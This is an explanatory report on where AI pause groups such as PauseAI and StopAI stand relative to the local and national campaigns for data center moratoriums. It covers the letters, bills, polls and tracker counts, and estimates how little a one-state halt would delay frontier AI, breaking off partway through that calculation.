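# Where PauseAI, StopAI and similar groups stand on data center opposition

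## What are the pause and stop groups, and how did data centers become a political fight?

PauseAI and StopAI are activist groups that want governments to halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Their members fear that companies will build systems nobody can control, which could lead to human extinction. Their campaigns often refer to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models at a given time, and "superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. A few companies make frontier AI, and nobody has built superintelligence yet.

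Since 2025, a second and much larger movement has opposed data centers. A data center is a building full of computers, and the ones at issue train AI models or run them for users. Opponents are mostly neighbors of a proposed site, and they talk about water, electricity bills, noise and secrecy far more than about superintelligence.

### The groups that want a pause or a ban

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, Netherlands, in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger of AI, and the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its later protests targeted government summits and AI companies. Members protested outside the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in February 2024. In June 2025 they protested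 at Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments.

PauseAI wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. Training makes a model and inference runs the finished model for users, so the pause would leave existing chatbots switched on. Development could resume once developers had shown it to be safe and democratic institutions could control it. PauseAI's international body wants a binding treaty to impose the pause, because developers could otherwise continue in any country that didn't join.

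The name PauseAI covers several legally separate bodies. PauseAI Global, the international one, is a Dutch foundation whose registered goal, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, is to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI". PauseAI US is a California nonprofit corporation, and PauseAI UK is a British limited company. According to dates published by PauseAI, the British company dates from December 2023, the American corporation from January 2024 and the Dutch foundation from February 2024.

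They also have different leaders. In early 2026 PauseAI listed Maxime Fournes as chief executive of PauseAI Global, Meindertsma as chair of its board, Holly Elmore as executive director of PauseAI US, and Joseph Miller for PauseAI UK. Elmore still held her post that October, when Shapira interviewed her on the podcast Doom Debates in the episode *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*

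According to PauseAI, national groups set strategy for their own countries and typically keep their own websites and social media accounts. PauseAI Global has some control over its chapters, which sign a common charter and use the name under a licence it can revoke. But it describes PauseAI US as a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach. Elmore therefore speaks for PauseAI US at most, and Fournes does not speak for it. This matters because most of the data center fights are in the United States.

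These groups are small. PauseAI Global put its total spending from 2023 to mid-2026 at under $600,000, and it counted about 300 people at a London march in February 2026 that it called the biggest AI safety protest to date. PauseAI UK called another London march for November 21, 2026, which Shapira (2026) advertised to his listeners in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* Such groups often complain about a lack of money. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026), who founded the advocacy group Humans in Control, argues that grassroots organizations have had far less funding than other parts of AI safety. Gates is appealing to donors, and the groups themselves wrote most of the descriptions in that roundup.

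StopAI is smaller and more confrontational than PauseAI. Activists in the San Francisco Bay Area formed it in 2024. It demands a permanent ban on developing artificial superintelligence, while PauseAI asks for a halt that could be lifted. StopAI relies on civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and nonviolently and accepting arrest. Its members have blocked the entrances of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested several of them for it. PauseAI Global uses protests to show politicians how many voters care, and it lists association with illegal action among the things that could ruin its reputation.

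Policy-focused safety organizations worry about the same catastrophic risks but work mainly through research, lobbying and legislation. For example, ControlAI briefs legislators, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafts proposals for governing frontier AI.

### How the data center fight works

Data centers cover large areas of land, use a lot of electricity and need water for cooling. A developer who wants to build one usually has to apply to a local planning body, often needs a change of zoning (the rules on what may be built where), and sometimes seeks a water permit or a tax break. Residents can try to influence each of these decisions.

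In a typical data center dispute in Wake County, North Carolina, the development firm Natelli Investments planned six buildings, each about 70 feet tall, on some 190 acres, with a power demand of 250 megawatts. Residents protested, gathered petitions and went to public meetings to object to the water use, the effect on air quality and the cost. The firm withdrew its annexation and rezoning applications early in 2026, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Data center hate is snowballing*. It blamed changes to the zoning ordinance that had delayed construction. It is hard to tell from outside whether the protests or the ordinance ended the project, and the same is true of many cases that trackers attribute to local opposition.

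The opponents come from both parties. In Republican-controlled South Carolina, a Republican-led bill would restrict tax incentives for data centers. Miquel Vila, lead researcher at the tracking project Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that environmental harm tends to bring in Democrats, while Republicans object to secrecy, the effect on property values and utility rates, and changes to an area's identity. Campaigners writing in Waging Nonviolence, an outlet that covers protest movements, describe farmers driving tractors to city hall in Central Oregon and a beauty salon worker in Maryland who quit her job and led a successful campaign for a moratorium. The national organizations Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP also back a coalition of about 500 groups.

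Secrecy causes as much anger as any physical effect. Developers often work through shell companies and ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may not learn who is coming until talks are well advanced. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) describes a project that used 29 million gallons of water over fifteen months before low water pressure alerted people nearby. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade, a range wide enough for either side to cite. The companies answer that critics exaggerate, particularly about water, and supporters point to jobs and tax revenue.

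A town or county that wants to stop a project can refuse the rezoning or deny the permit. It can also write rules on setbacks, noise or water that the developer cannot meet, or ban data centers from its zoning code altogether. The tool that has spread fastest is the moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or building new data centers, which gives officials time to write permanent rules. Many places now adopt one before any developer has applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives several examples from that summer:

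- Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring town across the Minnesota border.
- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused new construction for 18 months, also in June.
- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month halt in August because developers had approached neighboring communities.
- Independence County, Arkansas, went furthest, with a moratorium through 2031. Officials cited the limited local water supply, although nobody had proposed a specific project.

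In some places, voters can act on data centers directly through ballot measures. By late September, seventeen had advanced in the 2026 election cycle, on matters such as zoning, noise limits and whether new projects should need voter approval.

Higher levels of government can override local control over data centers. West Virginia's HB 2014, a 2025 law, removes zoning power over large data centers from counties and towns. Ireland passed legislation under which large applications bypass local councils. National intervention can also help opponents, as it did in the Dutch town of Zeewolde, where Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data center in February 2021. Officials had negotiated with the company for two years while keeping its name out of the public record. Campaigners lost the council vote in December 2021. Over the following months, the Dutch government halted new data centers of that size,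 local elections gave a party opposed to the project a majority on the council, and the Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. The company gave up in July 2022. The Zeewolde fight predates the American wave of opposition, and the campaigners won it mostly at the national level.

### How large the opposition has become

The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, which S&P Global identifies as an initiative of 10a Labs, an AI security firm. Data Center Watch dates the turning point to the second quarter of 2025, when it found 20 projects delayed or canceled. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in that quarter, roughly matching the whole of 2025. Active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 in the same three months, across 49 states, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide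 moratoriums.

The next quarter was lower, with 45 projects worth $68 billion blocked or delayed between April and June, according to Data Center Watch figures that Tom's Hardware relayed from a Bloomberg report. Data Center Watch also counted 843 groups, only ten more than in March. For July to September, another tracker, Relae, counted only outright cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives Relae's figures as 16 projects worth an estimated $64 billion, up from seven projects in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments stopped eleven of them, seven by formal denial and four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae's lower count isn't evidence of a decline from the previous quarter, because Data Center Watch also counts delayed projects.

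The dollar figures call for some caution because they rest on planned investment, and developers announce far more than they build. Some of the money might never have been spent anyway. Data Center Watch also sells its detailed reports, so it has an interest in the subject seeming important. The project count is probably more reliable.

Construction has meanwhile far outpaced cancellations. Cleanview, a firm that tracks building sites by satellite, found that developers started 8.4 gigawatts of new capacity in the third quarter of 2026, down 28% from a record spring but up 55% from a year earlier. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), October was then the second-biggest month on record, and 58 gigawatts were under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating. Opposition has stopped individual projects, but so far it has not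 visibly stopped the boom.

In a Gallup survey of March 2–18, 2026, published as *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% of American adults opposed building an AI data center in their local area. Strong opponents made up 48% of all adults, and strong supporters only 7%. Fewer people, 53%, opposed a local nuclear power plant. Majorities in every party group opposed a local data center, though Democrats were more often strongly opposed (56%) than Republicans (39%). Gallup had never asked the question before, so the survey doesn't show a trend. A Heatmap Pro poll that Rogelberg reported in June also found seven in ten opposed. Both polls asked about a building near the respondent's home, and a person can oppose that while accepting the same building elsewhere.

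By the autumn the issue had reached national politics. Protesters had staged 142 demonstrations in 42 states over one July weekend. President Trump said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor", and backers of the industry claimed that Chinese money was funding the campaigns. Experts told Rogelberg there was little evidence for that claim. After the November midterm elections, Cleanview counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause on data centers. Those states account for 41% of the country's planned data center capacity.

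That last use of the word "pause" is where the two movements overlap and are easiest to confuse. AI companies need the computing power, or compute, in data centers to train and run their models, so stopping enough data centers would slow the companies down. But most opponents of a data center would be satisfied by changes that do nothing to address fears of superintelligence. In Uruguay, campaigners went to court in 2022 and learned that Google planned to cool a data center with 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Google later agreed to shrink the project and cool it without water, and it went ahead. That was a large concession to people worried about their water supply, but to PauseAI or StopAI it would have been one more data center. A halt on frontier training, in turn, would not by itself stop anyone from building a data center beside a farm in Arkansas to run existing models.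 The question for the pause groups is whether slowing the same industry is reason enough to campaign together when the two sides would be satisfied by such different outcomes.

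## What do the moratorium calls ask for, and which pause or safety groups signed them?

The American environmental group Food & Water Watch organized the data center movement's two largest public letters, and it published the name of everyone who signed the December 2025 one. Neither StopAI nor any branch of PauseAI signed that letter. ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and five other organizations that campaign against AI companies or work on AI risk didn't sign it either. Those five are the activist groups Pull the Plug and Humans First, the Future of Life Institute (the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months), the Center for AI Safety (which does research and advocacy), and Encode (which lobbies for AI laws).

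The evidence about who supported later calls is weaker, because their organizers publicly named only some supporters or did not ask anyone to sign. The calls also differ considerably in what they would stop and for how long.

### The letters to Congress

In Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), dated December 8, more than 230 organizations asked Congress to halt the approval and construction of new data centers nationwide. The halt would cover new data centers of every size, including those for cryptocurrency, but not those already operating. It would have no fixed end date and would last until Congress enacted "adequate regulations" to protect communities, families, health and the environment. The signers didn't specify what those regulations should contain.

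Most of the signers' reasons concern electricity, water and climate. They wrote that if the number of data centers tripled in five years, the buildings would use as much electricity as about 30 million households and, for cooling, as much water as 18.5 million households. They also blamed the build-out for most of a 21.3% rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024. That probably overstates its effect, since fuel prices jumped in 2022 for other reasons.

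The signers objected to AI itself on economic and social grounds, listing lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration. They cited an unnamed AI executive's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. They did not mention human extinction or losing control of AI systems.

More than 520 organizations sent Congress a second letter on June 11, 2026. According to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), they wanted a halt on new "hyperscale" data centers, the very large ones that big technology companies use. This was narrower than the December demand, which had no size limit. The reasons had hardly changed, and the excerpt that Food & Water Watch published repeats the December letter's opening word for word.

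Food & Water Watch and seven other groups launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition on the same day to support local campaigns and press for a national halt. Its slogan, "No New Data Centers!", sounds permanent, but the coalition asks lawmakers for a pause. Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organizing director, left both possibilities open, saying she wanted time to consider "not how, but if this industry can operate in a responsible, sustainable manner".

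Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) cites Heatmap surveys in which 61% of people supported a nationwide moratorium and seven in ten opposed a data center near their homes. The small gap suggests that most opponents object to data centers beyond their own neighborhoods, though the 61% figure comes from a campaign that benefits from it.

### The federal bill

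Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a national moratorium bill on March 25, 2026, describing it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" (Office of Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* is narrower. It would stop construction but would not limit the training of new models in existing data centers.

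A facility would count as an AI data center if its operator used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. A facility would also count, whatever its use, if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had one of two features common in AI computing:

- It can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack, the cabinet that holds the servers.
- Its cooling system brings liquid to individual components or submerges the hardware in liquid.

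Twenty megawatts is less than a tenth of what the developer planned in Wake County. Connected buildings under common ownership would count as one facility, so a company couldn't avoid the moratorium by splitting a campus into small facilities.

The bill would stop construction of new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones. Work could not "commence or proceed", so builders would also have to stop projects already under way. That would halt much of the 58 gigawatts that Cleanview counted under construction in the autumn.

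The halt would have no fixed length. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws that ensure the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Government policies prevent job losses from AI, and AI companies share their wealth with the public.
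- New or upgraded AI data centers do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, and they receive no government subsidies.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each project, and construction creates union jobs.

Congress would also have to state in those laws that the moratorium is over. If it passed strict safety rules for AI but did nothing about union jobs or electricity bills, the halt would continue. A later Congress could repeal the whole act, but ending the moratorium on the sponsors' terms would be a long process.

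Federal approval of AI products is the condition in the bill that comes closest to what the pause groups want. But the government would review a product before its release, while PauseAI wants developers to stop before training a more capable system. Under the bill's conditions, a company could still train such a system and use it internally without approval.

The bill would also require the Commerce Department, from the day it became law, to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage systems for use in AI data centers or in large-scale training and deployment. The ban would apply to every country without laws comparable to those needed to end the American halt, and it would cover resale between foreign countries. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would probably apply to American allies too, though officials would have some room to decide which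 laws are "comparable."

Sanders's office defended the export ban as a way to stop a race to be "the first to build an AI that destroys the planet". The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, lists protection from "existential risks" among the things foreign laws must achieve, but the bill itself doesn't use that phrase. PauseAI relies on a treaty to stop developers from moving abroad, while the bill would use American control over hardware.

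Catastrophic risk appears most directly in the bill's findings, the opening passage in which Congress gives its reasons. The first group of findings covers warnings about "catastrophic consequences", most of them about jobs. One quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who expects AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The only probability of human extinction comes from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of AI causing it at 10 to 20 percent. The findings do not mention water or household electricity bills, and the only data center they mention is one that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana.

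The second group of findings is about regulation and "reasonable pauses", and some of the quotations are weaker than that heading suggests. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic set a similar condition about other countries. In the 2023 passage quoted, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for coordination among developers but not for a pause. The strongest support comes from the 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The Future of Life Institute organized both, although the bill doesn't name it. These findings create no legal duties, so Congress could enact the bill without accepting a ban on superintelligence.

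Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. Her office's press release, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), summarizes the safety condition a little differently from the Senate announcement, replacing "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability". This change in press release wording probably means little, particularly since Ocasio-Cortez still spoke in the release of "the existential harm AI poses to our society".

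### New York's one-year halt

New York's halt is already in force, and it is much more modest than either letter or the federal bill. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that made New York the first state with a statewide moratorium. AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) puts its length at "up to a year". However, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), by Foley & Lardner, a law firm that advises businesses, notes that the order has no fixed deadline. The halt ends when a state agency finishes studying how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year.

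The order pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers capable of using 50 megawatts or more. It doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs only local approval can go ahead. Developers whose state applications were complete before July 14 can also proceed. The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or specified research.

Hochul's reasons were utility bills, water and noise. The order also raises the question of who should pay for grid upgrades, noting that by May developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers. The justification does not include catastrophic AI risk. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, and a plumbers' and pipefitters' union were among those who objected. WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the trade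 group feared companies would invest elsewhere and the union complained of lost jobs.

Legislators had passed a tougher moratorium in early June. The bill would impose a one-year halt on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, and require public hearings before future permits. Food & Water Watch's coalition promised to press Hochul to sign it. By November 23 she had neither signed nor vetoed it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), and she had until the end of the year to decide.

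That month Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate. She supported "smart guardrails" in principle but thought this bill was too broad and might violate free-speech protections. A politician can therefore halt data centers and still reject a fairly mild rule on AI itself, so a governor's support for a moratorium is weak evidence of support for a pause.

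Maine's legislature passed the country's first statewide moratorium before New York acted, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. Other governors have since used their own powers. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an October 2026 opinion article, reports that Oregon's governor halted state permits and that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas temporarily paused new ones.

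### The European campaign

Stop Dirty Data Centres held protests in Europe on November 6 and 7, 2026, backed by more than 100 organizations in 15 countries. The protests included a national march in Dublin, tours of data centers in London's Canary Wharf and a riverside walk in Madrid. The groups want an immediate moratorium on large data centers at the local, national and European levels. The European Commission, by contrast, plans to at least triple the European Union's data center capacity in five to seven years.

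The campaign presents the halt as temporary but ties its end to a democratic decision instead of a date. Its statement, which the news agency Anadolu quoted in Mesazhi's *Paralajmërohen protesta në mbarë Evropën kundër zgjerimit të qendrave të të dhënave*, calls for building to stop until citizens decide what would make AI and data centers serve people and the planet. That condition is even harder to measure than "adequate regulations".

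A British petition under the same name is more concrete. *Tell the Government to stop dirty data centres*, from the environmental charity Global Action Plan, asks the government to halt construction of AI data centers until it has a framework that settles how many data centers the country needs and for what, how other users will keep their access to power and water, how much environmental harm is acceptable, and how companies will report their consumption. The petition cites 50 gigawatts of requests for grid connections, more than Britain's peak winter demand. A government could meet all four conditions and still let developers build dozens of data centers for frontier AI.

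*Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* describes some organizers as opposed to any further data center building, so better planning would not satisfy them. Max Schulze, director of the Dutch digital rights group Leitmotiv, asked its reporters why anyone should build more when operators use only about 30% of capacity in the Netherlands and 35% in Germany.

The reasons given for the European protests include harms from AI already in use, and none of them depends on believing that superintelligence is possible. TechRadar's *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* (2026) lists surveillance and mental health alongside jobs, energy bills, water shortages and electronic waste. Michelle Thorne, whose Green Web Foundation supports the campaign, also cited dependence on American technology companies in *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide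 This Weekend*.

In the most disruptive protest, hundreds of people broke into a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam, and police arrested up to 200. Some carried signs reading "We say No to AI!" The Dutch group Geef Tegengas, which called the protest, campaigns against fossil fuels, extractivism and militarization. It objected that the site would use as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households and delay the construction of 30,000 homes. It is unclear whether the occupation was part of the campaign. One account published after the protests includes it, but Infobae's *Más de 100 grupos protestaron en 15 países de Europa* (2026) cites the trade publication DCD, which found that Geef Tegengas was not a recognized member.

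### Which pause or safety groups signed

The table covers the nine organizations introduced at the start of this section, with PauseAI's branches counted as one.

| Call | Supporters named publicly | Any of the nine among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Congress, December 2025 | All of the more than 230 signers | No |
| Letter to Congress, June 2026 | Eight in the announcement, out of more than 520 | Not among the eight |
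| Stop Data Centers Coalition, June 2026 | All eight members of the coordinating committee | No |
| Federal bill, March and June 2026 | No endorsing groups in either sponsor's announcement | Nothing to check |
| New York's executive order, July 2026 | None, since an order has no signers | Nothing to check |
| Stop Dirty Data Centres, November 2026 | A few in press reports, out of more than 100 | Not among those few |

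Only the December letter supports a firm conclusion. Its signers include Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth, Physicians for Social Responsibility and many local climate, faith and anti-pipeline groups. About fifty are from New York, far more than from any other state. Many signers had spent years fighting fracking, pipelines or nuclear plants, so the letter grew out of an existing environmental network. The signer closest to a technology campaign is probably the National Coalition Against Cryptomining.

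The coalition's coordinating committee has a similar makeup. Its members are Food & Water Watch, Citizens Action Coalition, GreenLatinos, MediaJustice, the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, Our Revolution, Pennsylvania Physicians for Social Responsibility and Third Act. One of the nine could be among the hundreds of supporters of the June letter and the European campaign whom the announcement and press reports did not name.

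A missing signature doesn't mean a group refused to sign. Food & Water Watch may never have approached the AI groups, and some of them may have had no reason to join an environmental letter that didn't mention their main concern. A group can also support or oppose data center campaigns without signing anyone else's letter.

Dream.Org, a nonprofit with programs on the environment, justice and technology, runs a petition called *Congress: Pause AI Until Climate & Communities are Considered*. It calls on Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, with the slogan "Pause AI. Set the Rules." Despite the similar name, Dream.Org has no evident connection with the organization PauseAI, which the petition page never mentions. The message provided for supporters to send covers land, power costs and how few permanent jobs data centers provide. It doesn't call for developers to stop training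 AI models.

No safety group signed the December letter, but at least one writer from the environmental campaign against data centers, who calls Food & Water Watch "our partner organization", has adopted the stop groups' central demand, a ban on superintelligence. The October article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, urged Democrats to support both that ban and a data center moratorium. It cites a September 29 Quinnipiac poll in which 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their communities. In the same poll, 79% of all voters thought safety mattered more than innovation in AI.

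The article doesn't treat the two demands equally. Nearly all of it is about electricity, water, pollution and electoral strategy, and it doesn't explain what superintelligence is or why governments should ban it. The poll doesn't make the case for a ban either, since voters who prefer safety to innovation may be thinking of scams or children's chatbots. The article is evidence that someone close to Food & Water Watch is willing to campaign for both demands at once, but not that the 500 groups that signed the June letter are, since they asked Congress only for a halt on building.

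## Would a data center moratorium bring about the pause these groups want?

A moratorium alone probably wouldn't bring about the pause these groups want. A halt in one state would delay frontier AI by hours to a few weeks, because developers can build elsewhere and keep training in the data centers they already have. A national halt backed by export controls could slow it much more, but companies could still train new models on existing chips, which PauseAI and StopAI want governments to prevent.

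### What the pause groups ask for

In the October version of its policy proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. Nobody could train a general-purpose AI system more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, without a guarantee that it is safe. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of these tests:

- It has more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
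- Its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that chips perform.
- Its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans, would be exempt. An international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and the release of new models. To catch cheating, PauseAI suggests measures such as tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centers and chip factories, and encouraging whistleblowers. Another version of the proposal, which the website AI for Less Suffering quotes, would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of a superhuman system even if it were safe.

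PauseAI's 2024 proposal mentions data centers only as places to inspect, and it doesn't ask governments to stop building them. It also considers a future in which someone could train a dangerous model on consumer hardware. For that case, PauseAI suggests limiting improvements in chips and the publication of training methods. A data center moratorium wouldn't help then, because the training wouldn't need a data center.

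PauseAI thinks individual countries should pause training now, and it singles out the United States, or even just California, where nearly all the leading companies are based. But in its *Theory of Change*, the group doubts that any single country will pause while its rivals stand to gain.

StopAI demands a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI, which it equates with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Such a ban needs no test for when development can resume, but it does need a clear line between legal and illegal AI, and that line is already in dispute. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that it might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he is right, a ban would come too late to prevent the development of at least one AGI model.

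Senator Sanders announced a second AI bill that same day, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It is much closer to what the pause groups want than the construction halt he had proposed in March. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary, describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, which resembles StopAI's demand. It also describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place, which resembles PauseAI's demand, though only for one country. The sponsors define superintelligence broadly enough to include AI that merely matches people across a wide range of tasks. Sanders evidently thought a direct ban was still needed in addition to his construction halt.

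### What each proposal would stop

| | PauseAI's treaty | StopAI's ban | Construction halt in one state | Federal moratorium bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings | Still allowed | Not covered | Stopped in that state | Stopped nationwide |
| Existing compute | Open to monitoring and inspection | Off limits for developing smarter-than-human AI | Unaffected | Still usable, but no upgrades |
| Training | Needs approval, with a near-total halt above GPT-4's level | Banned for smarter-than-human AI | Continues | Continues in existing data centers |
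| Inference | Continues for existing models; new models need approval | Not covered, since the demand concerns development | Continues, perhaps at higher prices | Continues in existing data centers |
| Other countries | All UN members would sign | Addressed to governments in general | Unaffected | No AI hardware for countries without comparable laws |

Construction halts and the pause groups' demands overlap very little. PauseAI's proposed treaty would let companies build any number of new data centers to run approved models. A construction halt would not stop a company from training a far more powerful model in a data center it had already finished.

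David Krueger (2026), who supports a pause, reaches the same conclusion in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. He is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI risk. He wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on AI development, and he thinks a moratorium on new data centers "isn't enough" to achieve it. In a paper with a team of 26 researchers, he proposes that manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI and switch to "inference-only" chips, which would only run approved models. A smuggled or stolen inference-only chip would be useless for building a more capable model.

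Krueger's plan would stop training but let data centers keep operating, which is nearly the opposite of a construction halt. It also depends on governments controlling the chips that already exist. His team estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them, but the team advocates the plan, and nobody has tried to do it.

### Why a local ban may barely slow frontier AI

The blogger Andy Masley has spent much of the past two years correcting exaggerated claims about AI's water and energy use. He also worries about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. In a 2026 essay, he sets out the case against local bans in some detail, though he calls his views on how the two subjects relate speculative.

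The main problem is that blocked projects move elsewhere. A data center used to train AI doesn't have to be near its users, so it mostly needs power and empty land. Land is plentiful. Masley estimates that all the country's data center buildings in 2028 will together cover about as much ground as Disney World. Power is harder to find, but when one county rejects a project, other counties usually compete for the project. Masley's impression is that the big AI companies usually go somewhere else rather than fight local opposition.

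Writers who don't share his worries about AI agree with him on this. In Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, the economist Allison Schrager writes that state control over data centers is largely an illusion, since another state will build what the first one refuses. *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, published on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion in August 2026, argues that when states like New York turn an industry away, it goes to places like Texas.

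By then, however, Texas, where developers usually turn instead, had paused new data centers too, making relocation harder. It is unclear whether the pause will last. Krueger describes Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, as having campaigned on an immediate moratorium. But the National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* cites a New York Times report that she and other winners want projects to benefit their communities and don't want to stop them entirely.

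A moratorium can also push data centers into other countries. Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022 because of their energy and land use. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge but was writing in her own name, notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon went on to commit billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This suggests that the pause pushed investment abroad, though some of that money might have gone there anyway.

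Nobody in this debate offers a count of how many blocked projects moved elsewhere. The blog Live in the Future reported in July 2026 that, according to Bernstein Research, opposition had stranded 38 gigawatts of planned capacity. The blog's figures should be treated with caution, because it also puts the country's operating capacity at about 15 gigawatts, far below Cleanview's figure of 65. A stranded project also isn't necessarily lost compute, since the same company may have built the same capacity in another county. The pace of construction that Cleanview recorded in the autumn suggests that developers are still finding sites.

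AI companies can also reallocate the chips they already have, which they divide between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. If bans leave a company short of chips, it can protect training by raising prices or limiting customers' use. Masley therefore expects restrictions to make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary people while the training runs that worry him continue. He considers this bad for safety, because models would keep improving while the public had less experience of what they can do. Companies can only cut back service so far, though, because customers help pay for training.

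Finally, frontier training happens at very few sites, "maybe a dozen" campuses by Masley's count, and most are far from large groups of neighbors who might oppose them. He knows of none that has been blocked locally. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing capacity, finds that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each been the largest at some point. A ban that covered one of these campuses would hurt its owner, but competitors would keep training.

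A ban on new applications is also slow to take effect. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that an ordinary large data center takes one to two years to build and the very largest take two to three. Epoch's tracking of actual sites, in *AI data centers*, however, shows the largest going from empty land to operation in under two years. On either timeline, companies will train next year's models in buildings already standing or under construction, which many moratoriums do not cover.

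### How much time would a one-state ban buy?

According to Masley, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks a one-year ban in a single state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. That estimate assumes developers build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley finds this unrealistic, so he expects the delay to be even shorter.

Masley reports the result and that one assumption but not the arithmetic, and no published version of Narayanan's calculation has turned up. It is unclear which state he had in mind, how fast he thinks compute is growing, or how he estimates progress from compute. The estimate is best treated as an informed guess by a well-known researcher.

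A simple calculation shows what any such estimate depends on. The numbers below are illustrative and are not Narayanan's. Suppose the compute available for AI grows by a factor g every year, and a ban removes a fraction f of it. Developers are left with (1 − f) of what they would have had. They get back to the original level after d years, when growth has made up for the missing part:

(1 − f) × g^d = 1

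Solving for d gives the delay in years:

d = −ln(1 − f) / ln(g)

Suppose that compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and that the blocked projects would have supplied 6% of it. If developers build none of them elsewhere, f is 6% and the delay is about 25 days. If they rebuild nine-tenths of the capacity in other states, f falls to 0.6% and the delay to about 2.4 days.

The growth rate matters too. The faster compute grows, the sooner developers make up for what they lost:

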